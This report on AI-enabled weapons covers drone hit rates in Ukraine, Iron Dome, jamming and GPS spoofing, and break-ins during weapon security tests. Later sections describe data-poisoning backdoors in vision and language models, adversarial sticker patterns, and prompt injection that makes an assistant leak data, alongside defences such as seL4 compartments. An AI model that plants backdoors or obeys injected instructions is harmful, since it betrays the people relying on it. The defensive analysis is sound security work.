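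Headquarters software performed better than the drones. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the Army was testing a command network that combines more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers in one interface. Military officials said data sharing had cut the time needed to plan missions and inform the troops by two thirds. The Journal also credited AI tools with much faster intelligence analysis and target selection, but summaries of its report disagree about whether this happened in the exercise (Minval Politika) or in real operations (Sky News Arabia).

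None of these figures shows that the plans or targets were better. Speed did not prevent the strike on the school in Minab. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the network functional but not optimized, according to Geekweek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*.

### Self-guided drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has much more experience with learned components in combat. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, about 10,000 of them AI-enhanced, and cites one analyst's estimate that it wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range drones received AI guidance on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range drones in 2026.

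The most detailed hit rates come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers. RSIS (2026), from a research school in Singapore, gives a count of strikes that outside analysts have assessed.

| Measure | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Success of most small, cheap piloted drones | 10–15% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
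| Success of highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| Success with self-guidance in the last stretch | 70–80% | Military organizations and companies, to CSIS |
| Hit rate of many drones under heavy jamming early in the war | 10–15% | The manufacturer Anduril, in Chomsky |
| Medium-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles, May 2026 | 130 | Outside analysts, cited by RSIS |

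None of these sources gives a hit rate for Russian drones. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that both sides' drones with learned functions still needed general guidance from an operator.

The low figure for piloted drones is fairly credible, since soldiers and a manufacturer gave much the same number. The high figure for self-guided drones is less certain because it comes from people who use or sell them, and no published trial supports it. It is also unclear which drones it counts. A self-guided drone has to get close enough to lock onto its target before the guidance can help, so

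P(hit) = P(reaches lock) × P(hits after lock)

The 70–80% figure could be the share of all launched drones that hit, which would require at least that share to survive the flight to the target. It could instead count only drones that locked onto a target. In that case, if half of all drones are lost before lock-on, only 35–40% of launches succeed, which would still be more than twice an ordinary pilot's rate.

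Self-guidance helps novices most. CSIS says it makes success three to four times more likely, but the improvement over a highly skilled pilot is 1.4 to 2.7 times. Soldiers can learn to use the guidance in a day or less, which matters to an army short of skilled pilots. A hit doesn't necessarily destroy the target, because current systems can usually hit a tank but not a chosen weak point on it.

Self-guidance makes such a difference mainly because of jamming. Portable Russian jammers break radio links within about 200 to 300 metres of whatever they protect. In combat, the drones' software can recognize a target from about one kilometre on average, so a pilot can lock on while the link still works and the drone can fly the last few hundred metres without it. Pilots also see the video two to three seconds late, which makes moving vehicles hard to hit when steering manually.

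Bad weather can cancel this advantage. If fog prevents the camera from recognizing a vehicle until the drone is 250 metres away, and a jammer breaks the link at 300 metres, the pilot loses the video before the drone can lock onto the vehicle. Wind and batteries also limit range, regardless of software. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, says in CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* that 20 kilometres is a dependable range for the unit's strike drones, and that they cannot reach 35 kilometres in a strong headwind.

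Volkov also reports that the learned targeting software makes errors around trees and sometimes labels a glinting puddle as a vehicle. Operators therefore have to double-check its locks, which they can do only while they still have video. CSIS lists decoys and camouflage among the main obstacles to automatic recognition, but says AI can overcome some of them. Developers keep retraining the models as each side changes its disguises, so a hit rate from one month may not hold the next.

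When Volkov spoke, simpler drones that trail an optical fibre still dominated the battlefield. The fibre carries video and commands, so radio jamming cannot cut the link and a human can steer until impact. Axe, writing in July 2026, thinks AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem.

The software on Ukraine's long-range strike drones may select targets as well as steer. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) cites Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that operators fly the drones to a designated target area, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. Under the US definition, such a drone is an autonomous weapon only if the software, rather than the operator, picks the specific object to hit, such as a particular fuel tank.

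### Why automated rocket defence works

Israel's Iron Dome, the best-known success of automation in combat, has shot down thousands of short-range rockets since 2011. Its radar tracks each rocket, a computer predicts where it will land, and the battery fires only if that point is in an area it protects. Soldiers supervise the process and can intervene. The Israeli military says the system stops around 90% of the rockets it targets. Some outside physicists argued in the early years that the true rate was far lower, because an interceptor can explode near a rocket without destroying its warhead. But the military, unlike most users of attack drones, can check its figure against the number of rockets that land in protected areas.

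Several features of rocket defense help Iron Dome. Once a rocket's engine stops, equations can predict its path, so the central calculation needs no learned model. Few civilian objects move like a rocket. Attackers have fired so many rockets that engineers could keep correcting the system under real conditions. A false alarm also usually wastes an interceptor without killing anyone. In March 2018, Iron Dome fired about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza because its settings were too sensitive. The same number of false alarms from a drone that attacks trucks could have killed 20 drivers. Patriot automates a similar task, but its false alarms in 2003 killed friendly aircrew.

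Results also depend heavily on the target. Ukraine often stops more than 85% of long-range attack drones such as the Shahed, but it stopped only 10.2% of ballistic missiles in 2026, according to CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*. Automation explains only part of the first figure, because Shaheds are slow and Ukrainians shoot many of them down with machine guns or human-piloted interceptor drones. Ballistic missiles arrive far faster, and few of Ukraine's weapons can reach them, though one that can, Patriot, is also among the most automated.

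### What the records leave out

A failed trial can be worth its cost. Hart, in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build*, argues that an explosion on a test range is better than one on the battlefield. Hart has an interest in the matter, since he is writing a book with Palantir's technology chief, but the argument is sound if engineers find the cause and test the repair. Defense Tech Signals' *The Arsenal Isn’t Ready Yet* accepts that tests should produce failures, but objects to companies that advertise a weapon as ready for battle and then excuse its faults as those of a prototype. The objection applies to Anduril's Altius, which the company had already sent to Ukraine and called battle-ready before the crashes in November 2025.

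Trials are also better at revealing frequent failures than rare ones. A ten-day trial in the desert will reveal a battery that overheats every afternoon, but it is unlikely to reveal that a recognition model mistakes one ambulance in 1,000 for an armoured vehicle, especially if soldiers choose the targets themselves.

Wartime figures can mislead for different reasons, because armies publish successes more readily than failures and do not assign weapons to targets at random. For example, we cannot calculate a success rate from the 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles without knowing the number of launches.

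Even an honest count can mislead. Suppose self-guided and piloted drones are equally good, and both hit 80% of easy targets and 20% of hard ones. If commanders send the self-guided drones mostly against easy targets (90% of the time) and the piloted ones mostly against hard targets (also 90%), the rates will be

self-guided: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

piloted: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%

The self-guided drones would appear almost three times as good. Jamming is a strong reason to think much of the real difference in Ukraine comes from the guidance, but nobody has published results broken down by target and weather, which would show how much.

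A hit rate also doesn't measure whether the weapon hit the right target. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reports one Ukrainian pilot's claim that a strike about 20 kilometres away, on what appeared to be a Russian tank, would have been impossible without AI guidance. Even if the target was an inflatable decoy, the guidance worked and the strike counts as a hit.

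## How can an opponent attack the weapon through its links, supply chain and sensors?

An opponent can jam or imitate a weapon's signals, break into its computers, tamper with its software before delivery, or mislead its sensors. Jamming and decoys have defeated many weapons in war, and testers have taken control of American weapon systems with simple tools. Attacks on machine-learning models work well in experiments, but there is little public evidence of how well they work in battle.

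A weapon's attack surface is all the points where an opponent can put data into it, take data out or interfere with it. Learned components enlarge this surface because an opponent can also tamper with a model's training images or change the scenes the weapon's sensors later capture.

| Point of entry | What an attacker can gain | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | The weapon loses its operator, or the attacker watches its video | Encryption, changes of frequency, optical fibre, autonomy |
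| Satellite navigation | The weapon goes to the wrong place | Encrypted signals, motion sensors, cameras that recognize the ground |
| Computers and networks | Control of the weapon, or false data on a commander's map | Limits on access, monitoring, isolation of critical software |
| Suppliers and updates | Hidden code in every copy of the weapon | Checks on code and on where it came from |
| Training data | A model that fails when it sees a mark the attacker chose | Control over who can add or change data |
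| Sensors | Missed targets, or strikes on decoys and civilians | Several kinds of sensor, frequent retraining |
| Text that a language model reads | False advice, leaked secrets, unauthorized actions | Limits on what the model can do |

### Jamming and false signals

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequency a drone uses to receive commands. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a jammer beside the target has a great advantage over a pilot many kilometres away. If the link can tolerate noise *M* times as strong as the pilot's signal, the jammer breaks it within a distance of

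jammer's reach = distance to pilot × √(jammer's power / (M × pilot's power))

Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres away, the jammer has the same power as the pilot's transmitter, and *M* is 1,000. The jammer then breaks the link within about 316 metres. That is close to the 200 to 300 metres reported for portable Russian jammers in Ukraine, although hills and antennas change the real figure. The pilot would need four times the power to halve the jammer's reach, but a stronger signal also makes the pilot easier to find.

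Satellite navigation is easier to jam because its signals come from about 20,000 kilometres away and are very faint on the ground. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2023 that Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, at first hit about 70% of its targets in Ukraine, but only 6% six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. The shell contains no learned model, but any drone that navigates by GPS has the same weakness.

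An opponent can also imitate GPS satellites, which is called spoofing. In 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas broadcast false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone at a test range in New Mexico. Its navigation system calculated that it was rising, so its autopilot made it dive, and a safety pilot had to take over. The drone used unencrypted civilian signals. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate, but an opponent can still jam them.

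A drone can check its satellite position against its motion sensors, but these drift, so the software must accept some disagreement between the two. If it allows for 10 metres of drift a minute, a false satellite signal could move the reported position by 100 metres in ten minutes without raising an alarm. A camera that compares the ground with a stored map can limit the error, except over water, in fog or where shelling has changed the landscape.

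Intercepting a link can be easier than breaking it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2009 that militants in Iraq had used a $26 program to record unencrypted video from American Predator drones. US officials had known about the weakness since the 1990s but assumed that local opponents would not know how to exploit it. The militants could see what the Americans were watching, but there was no evidence that they had taken control of a drone.

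### Satellites that belong to someone else

Drones that fly beyond the reach of an ordinary radio often depend on commercial satellites. Ukraine's forces rely heavily on Starlink, which belongs to the American company SpaceX. On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, which SpaceX blamed on its own software. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front.

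The owner of a link can also refuse service. In 2022, SpaceX's chief, Elon Musk, turned down a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for a drone-boat attack on the Russian fleet. This gave a company a veto over a military operation.

Attackers can disable a satellite service through its equipment on the ground. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers got into the ground network that managed KA-SAT, a satellite internet service run by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems and knocked tens of thousands of them offline. The United States, the European Union and Britain blamed Russia. A second satellite service would be a useful backup against such an attack if it did not depend on the same ground equipment.

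### Break-ins at weapon computers

A weapon with no internet connection still takes in data through radio and radar receivers and maintenance equipment. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed security tests that the Pentagon carried out between 2012 and 2017. Testers found that nearly all the major systems under development they examined had weaknesses that could stop a mission. Two testers got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems ran commercial software that still had its default password, which testers looked up online.

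Once inside, one team could watch the operators' screens and manipulate the system. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

Operators often failed to notice when testers broke into their systems. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone detecting it. In another test, the team rebooted the system, but the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed. A third system had an intrusion alarm that correctly detected the testers, but it was always red, so operators had stopped paying attention to it.

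Learned components may make sabotage even harder to detect. If a targeting model mislabels four objects in ten in normal use, its users have little reason to suspect sabotage when it mislabels another.

Known weaknesses were not always fixed. One team found that only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier test had been fixed, and it used the others to take control again. Officials blamed a contractor's error. Repairs can also be slow for good reason, because a faulty patch is far more dangerous in a missile than in an email program. One programme was supposed to install patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months.

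Some programme officials told GAO that the tests were unrealistic because testers had inside information about the systems. Test organizations replied that this information made up for their limited time and money. One team had only 41 hours with a system, while a determined opponent could spend years on it. The testers have the better argument, and their findings probably understate what a capable state could do. But the tests covered systems still under development, so developers may have fixed some of the weaknesses before the weapons entered service.

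GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that programmes were doing more security tests during development, but three of the five contracts GAO examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them. Contractors have to deliver only what the contract requires. GAO recommended that the services give their programmes guidance on writing these requirements. The Army did so in 2022. In May 2026 the Navy said it expected to finish its guidance, which would also cover the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation.

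### The Army's new command network

A command network can spread one weakness to many weapons. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control network, which it tested at Fort Irwin in 2026, connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that it should be treated as "very high risk". He warned that an opponent was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access.

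According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, any authorized user of the system could open all its applications and data, regardless of security clearance, and the system kept no record of what users did. The Army had not checked the security of some applications from outside suppliers. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws still to be assessed.

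Anduril, which led the project, replied that the memo was outdated and that the team had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped the Army rank and reduce the risks. These replies do not contradict the memo. Palantir's covers only its own software, while the flaws Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications.

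Why the missing access limits mattered so much is easy to calculate. Suppose the network has 40 applications, and each has a 1% chance of letting an attacker in during a given year. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

If every application can reach all the data, an attacker who breaks into one of them can reach it all too. Limiting each application to the data it needs confines the attacker to that data.

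The Army says it has since improved the network. Officials told Axios in August 2026 that every application goes through code scans and a risk assessment before it enters the network, and that scans continue while it is in use. During recent tests, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. The officials did not say what the investigators found. They also said an early version of the network required soldiers to type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, until commanders asked for a single login. That change probably helped security too, since people look for ways around checks that put them in danger.

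Other officials and members of Congress disagreed about how fast to proceed. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, one Army leader argued that moving too slowly was the biggest danger to national defence. But in December 2025 Congress was considering withholding half of the network's development money until it saw proof that the system worked (The Washington Times, 2025). In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, working with Palantir, to lead the network's shared data layer (Breaking Defense, 2026). The evidence of improvement comes almost entirely from the Army, which has not published a test report that outsiders could compare with the memo.

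### Suppliers, updates and poisoned data

The Pentagon depends on about 200,000 private companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). An attacker who gets into one supplier may reach all of its customers. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update of widely used network software from the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 organizations installed the update. The hackers had altered the software before the company signed it, so the update carried a genuine digital signature, which shows who released an update but not whether it is safe.

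An AI-enabled weapon needs updates more often than most systems because its models need retraining. Its developers may also start from a free model or public data that strangers could have altered. Deliberately corrupting training data is called data poisoning. Its most worrying form is the backdoor, which leaves a model working normally until a particular mark, called a trigger, appears in its input.

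In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added altered pictures to the training data of a road-sign detector so that it read a stop sign with a small sticker as a speed-limit sign. This backdoor worked on more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker, and the detector still performed well on ordinary signs. In a separate experiment, they retrained a backdoored model for Swedish signs. The backdoor's trigger still reduced the model's accuracy by 25% on average, so a buyer who retrains someone else's model may not remove its backdoor.

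Ordinary tests cannot find such a backdoor unless the trigger happens to appear in the test pictures. Even if testers knew that the trigger was a square of five by five black or white pixels, there would be 2²⁵ possible patterns, about 34 million, and 48,400 places to put each one in a picture 224 pixels wide and high. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all on one picture would take about 51 years. Real triggers can also have colours and unusual shapes. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the Air Force study on testing AI, therefore concludes that nobody can test for every trigger. It recommends strict control of access to the data and monitoring for falling performance in use. Monitoring would detect a backdoor that makes a model fail often, but probably not one that hides a single important vehicle.

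An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in a language model by poisoning a small amount of its training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this in models of four sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, but it was no harder to poison. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the study does not show that 250 documents could train a model to change a target list.

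An opponent can also poison training data without breaking into any computer system. When an army retrains its drones on pictures from the front, some of those pictures show scenes the opponent has arranged. If the opponent covers its tanks so well that human labellers mark them as haystacks, the next version of the model will learn the same mistake.

Keeping training data separate from networks in the field helps protect it, but the National Academies point out that this makes rapid retraining harder. Ukraine's developers need new pictures quickly because camouflage keeps changing. A compromise would be to use new pictures only after people who did not collect them have checked a random sample. If 1% of the pictures are poisoned, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned picture, although the checkers still have to recognize it.

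### Decoys and misleading patterns

An opponent can fool a weapon's sensors with decoys without knowing anything about its software. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers in Ukraine had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Suppose an army has 50 tanks and adds 150 decoys that a drone's model cannot distinguish from them. On average, one drone in four will then attack a real tank. If each drone costs $55,000, the average cost of an attack on a real tank rises from $55,000 to $220,000.

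Armies can also disguise real equipment so that software has more trouble recognizing it than people do. In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with car tyres spread over their wings. A human analyst can still recognize the bombers, but Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models had difficulty recognizing an aircraft covered in this way. Moore gave no error rates, so it is unclear how well the tyres worked.

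A subtler method is to calculate a pattern that exploits a particular model's weaknesses, which researchers call an adversarial input. The best-known example is a stop sign with stickers that a model classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues tested the stickers on image classifiers they had trained themselves, although DARPA (2019) described the example as an attack on a self-driving car. They report that the stickers caused the intended mistake in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car.

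Those classifiers received pictures already cropped to the sign. A weapon usually needs a detector, which has to find the object in a whole scene. In 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested the altered signs on two standard detectors, which still recognized them. Eykholt's group then adapted the attack by designing new patterns for a detector. Outdoors, the detector missed a stop sign with their stickers in 63.5% of video frames and one fully covered by a poster in 72.5%.

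DARPA ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to develop defences. Earlier defences worked against particular attacks their designers knew about, and GARD aimed for broader protection. It was due to end in 2024, when DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA had passed some of the programme's defences and tools to the Pentagon's AI office. DOT&E recommends several public tools from GARD, including a test platform and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns in public places. APRICOT's makers found it hard, but not impossible, to design patterns that still worked when distance, angle and light varied.

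GARD produced better tools for measuring the problem but no general solution. The National Academies found in 2023 that defences prepared for known attacks did not work against new ones, and that models often became less accurate as they became more robust. The image-recognition results from the 2026 verification competition show a similar trade-off.

The committee also thought that many published attacks were unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems, because they require unrestricted access to the model. This is reasonable for software in a guarded data centre but less convincing for cheap attack drones. An army that launches thousands of drones will lose some nearly intact, and the opponent may be able to recover the model from them, although encryption can make this harder. Even without the exact model, an opponent can design a pattern against a similar one, and the same pattern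 sometimes works against the weapon's model.

A newer DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to find out which attacks work outside the laboratory. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings when the programme began, so the risks were "largely unknown". The programme is building a red team of friendly attackers to test robots and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

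Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER programme, told SIGNAL Media that researchers had concentrated too much on the model (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*). An attacker could instead alter the surroundings, a sensor or the data on its way to the model, or combine these methods. The plan is to spend nine months on four exercises with ground robots, then repeat the work with drones. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the robots have colour cameras and laser scanners and the drones have colour and thermal cameras, so the attackers must consider several sensors at once. A printed pattern that deceives a colour camera may be invisible to a thermal one.

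Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract for this work. Until such work produces public results, the best available figures are success rates from attacks on road signs, which are a poor guide to how well an attack would work when the target is a tank under netting in the rain.

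### Instructions hidden in text

Language models receive their user's instructions and the material they are reading as one stream of text, so they may follow an instruction that someone has hidden in the material. This attack is called prompt injection. For example, a staff officer might ask a model to summarize captured documents, one of which contains an instruction to leave a certain bridge out of the summary. The opponent would not need to break into any computer, because the officer's own staff would load the document.

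The attack has worked on commercial products. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed that an email could make Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, send confidential data to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

Training a model to ignore hidden instructions helps, but attackers can adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Newer models may resist better, but a developer should measure this with attackers who know the defence.

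Limiting what the model can do gives stronger protection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that fixes the plan of action before the model reads any untrusted text. Ordinary software then blocks any step that would send data where it should not go. In a standard test, the system completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

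This matters for the AI agents in the Pentagon's Agent Network because much intelligence is text an opponent wrote, such as intercepted messages and websites. With the right limits on what an agent can do, a hidden instruction could not make it send coordinates to an artillery battery. The instruction could still make the agent's summary misleading, and a commander might act on that summary.

### The helicopter that flew on under attack

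The strongest public evidence that engineers can contain a break-in comes from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Its main test aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. One computer flies the aircraft, and a separate mission computer communicates with the ground station and handles the camera.

In 2013, professional hackers working for DARPA attacked the original version of the helicopter. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the hackers got in within an hour through faults in outside suppliers' components. They could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. The mission software was one large program running on Linux, so a weakness in any part of it gave access to everything.

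Boeing's engineers rebuilt the software in stages, which *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes:

1. They put the entire old system, including Linux, inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, on top of the seL4 kernel. This added no security, but it made the next stage possible.
2. They split the system into separate compartments for ground communications, the camera and the network, with narrow channels between them.
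3. They rewrote the critical communication and mission software in a language that prevents memory errors, and left the camera software in its own virtual machine.
4. They analysed whether the compartments and channels together gave the protection they wanted.

The kernel's proof guarantees that one compartment can affect another only through a channel the designers allowed. Commands from the ground pass through a component that checks whether they come from an authorized sender. The camera software has no direct path to the flight computer, but it can send data to the mission software, which checks the data before using it.

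The attackers then had six weeks to break into the new version and failed, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. DARPA then gave them a foothold inside the camera's compartment and all the source code and design documents. They could do what they liked to the camera but could not get out of its compartment.

In February 2017 the helicopter took off from Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard (DARPA mentions two pilots) and flew its route autonomously while the team attacked it. One attack began in the camera software and tried to reroute the helicopter into a no-fly zone invented for the test. The other came from a USB device, of the kind maintenance crews use to collect flight data, carrying a virus designed to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew on safely and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

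This is better evidence than a proof on paper because skilled people with full knowledge of the design tried to defeat it on a real aircraft. It also shows that engineers can protect an existing machine without proving all of its software correct. The flight computer ran a commercial operating system with no such proof and relied on the mission computer to keep attackers away. But a hostile state could work on an attack for far longer than six weeks, and the argument from the kernel's proof to the security of the whole helicopter was partly informal.

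The approach has since spread to other aircraft. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced that the Air Force would use related tools on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) combines seL4 with runtime monitors to protect existing drones and the widely used radio protocol that controls them. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its autonomy software unchanged inside a virtual machine on seL4 in a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. This arrangement is promising for learned components because engineers can confine a neural network without proving it correct.

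### What the compartments cannot protect

Compartments control which parts of a system can affect which others, but many attacks do not need to cross from one compartment to another. A jammer can still cut the helicopter's radio link, and an opponent can flood the receiver with messages that the helicopter has to reject. The designers could only specify what the helicopter should do when the link fails. Cofer and colleagues treat every command from an authorized user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, because a military operator may have a reason for it. They see no straightforward remedy if an attacker steals an authorized user's identity.

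Compartments also provide no check on whether permitted information is true. The mission software can reject an impossible position or a message in the wrong format. But if the recognition model misclassifies a decoy as a tank, it will report a tank at a plausible position through the proper channel, and the kernel will correctly deliver the report.

A safe flight also doesn't guarantee a successful mission. The helicopter could lose its camera and still get home, but an attack drone that loses its camera usually fails its mission. Designers therefore have to decide what a weapon must do after an attack disables one of its parts. Holding fire is normally the safest choice, but it means the opponent has succeeded in stopping the weapon from firing.

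The kernel's proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled, and a malicious chip from a supplier could make that assumption false. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, recommend that anyone who calls a system "verified" state exactly what the proof covers. This would help buyers who might otherwise think a verified kernel protects a drone from decoys.

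### Keeping the link or cutting it

An army could switch off a weapon's radio after launch so that an opponent couldn't use it to take over the weapon. Supervisors would then be unable to call the weapon back if a family walked up to the target. Whether the link is worth the risk depends on how often supervisors prevent mistakes and how likely a takeover is.

Suppose an army launches 1,000 weapons, and ten would attack the wrong target if left alone. Supervisors can stop 80% of these attacks when the link works, which is half the time. The link then prevents four wrong attacks:

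10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4

Now suppose that an attacker who breaks into the control network could turn all 1,000 weapons against the wrong targets. If the chance of a break-in is *p*, the link causes 1,000*p* wrong attacks on average, so the link does more good than harm only if *p* is below 0.4%. Even then, an army might prefer ten likely wrong attacks to a tiny chance of a thousand. Giving each group of weapons its own key would reduce that worst case, because an attacker who stole one key could redirect only one group.

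Designers could also reduce the danger by having the weapon accept only one command over its link after launch, an order to break off its attack. An opponent who forged that command would waste the weapon but could not redirect it. However, the weapon's operators could not send it to a better target or update its software in flight.

An opponent who can jam a weapon's link can partly determine whether a human supervises its attacks. A weapon designed to continue unless it is ordered to stop will attack unsupervised once a jammer blocks that order. Designers could instead make it break off whenever it stops receiving permission to continue, but then a cheap jammer would protect every target within its range. Encryption doesn't solve this problem, because it can prevent an opponent from forging messages but not from blocking them.

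Armies under heavy jamming therefore have a strong reason to let weapons continue without an operator. In Ukraine, a human still chooses the target before terminal guidance takes over, but a strong enough jammer can break the link before the drone locks on. In the example above, a jammer with 16 times the power would reach four times as far, or about 1.3 kilometres, which is beyond the average distance at which Ukrainian drones can recognize a target. The army would then have to use another link, such as optical fibre, or let the drone choose its own target.

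Better links could postpone that choice. Sofia and colleagues want trials of jamming-resistant communications and tests against deliberate attacks to begin in 2026 and 2027. They warn that much of the civilian technology Europe hopes to adapt has never had to work against an opponent.

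## Is it better to field many cheap weapons than a few highly assured ones?

Many cheap weapons are a better buy than a few highly assured ones when the target is clearly military, a small warhead can damage it and few civilians are nearby. In those cases, a successful attack costs a fraction of what it would with a cruise missile. But buying more weapons does not protect an army from a flaw they all share, and each extra launch is another chance to hit the wrong target.

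The Pentagon is investing heavily in cheap weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), it wants to avoid concentrating its firepower in a few expensive ships and aircraft, and to make opponents spend more on stopping each weapon than the weapon cost, which officials call a favourable cost exchange. A Patriot interceptor costs $4 million to $7 million, according to FlightGlobal's *New low-cost US attack drone offers strike range of over 400nm*, so an opponent who had to fire a similarly priced interceptor at a $55,000 drone would spend at least 70 times the drone's price. The advantage shrinks when the defender finds a cheaper method, as Ukraine has with machine guns and small interceptor drones.

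### What the weapons cost

| Weapon | Price each |
|---|---|
| Small attack drone | At most about $5,500 |
| LUCAS long-range attack drone | $10,000–55,000 |
| New low-cost US cruise missile | $218,000 (target price) |
| Ukrainian sea drone | About $250,000 |
| US autonomous boat | Up to a few million dollars |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | About $1.9–3.8 million |

LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, is an American copy of Iran's Shahed-136. FlightGlobal reports the system's price and its range of about 800 kilometres, citing a Pentagon fact sheet from March 2026. The figure for small drones is the $1.1 billion budget of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program divided by its goal of more than 200,000 drones. Both numbers appear in ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Opens $32M Solicitation for Reusable Bomber Drones*.

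The price of a Tomahawk depends on whether modifications are counted. The US Navy asked for 785 of them in its 2027 budget for $3.009 billion, or $3.8 million each, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Requests Major Strike Weapons Package in Budget Request* (2026). But Military Times (2026) reports that roughly half of that money is for modifications, which leaves about $1.9 million per missile. Figures for the low-cost cruise missile also differ. UNIAN's *США планируют закупить 28 тысяч недорогих крылатых ракет* gives a target price of $218,000, but the plan to buy 28,000 of them would cost $12.6 billion, or $450,000 each.

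Much of the difference between the boats probably comes from autonomy. People steer most Ukrainian sea drones by remote control, TRT World reports, while the US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command. An army that wants cheap, autonomous weapons may therefore have to compromise on price or autonomy.

### Cost per success

A weapon that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* launches on average for each success, so

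cost per success = price ÷ *p*

If a $55,000 LUCAS succeeds 40% of the time and a $2 million cruise missile 90% of the time, the results are

LUCAS: $55,000 ÷ 0.4 = $137,500

cruise missile: $2,000,000 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $2.2 million

Both probabilities are assumptions, and the Pentagon has not released a hit rate for LUCAS, but the comparison does not depend much on their exact values. The missile would be cheaper per success only if the drone succeeded less than once in 40 launches. Even if jamming cut the drone's success rate as sharply as it cut the Excalibur shell's in Ukraine (from 70% to 6%), each success would cost about $1.6 million.

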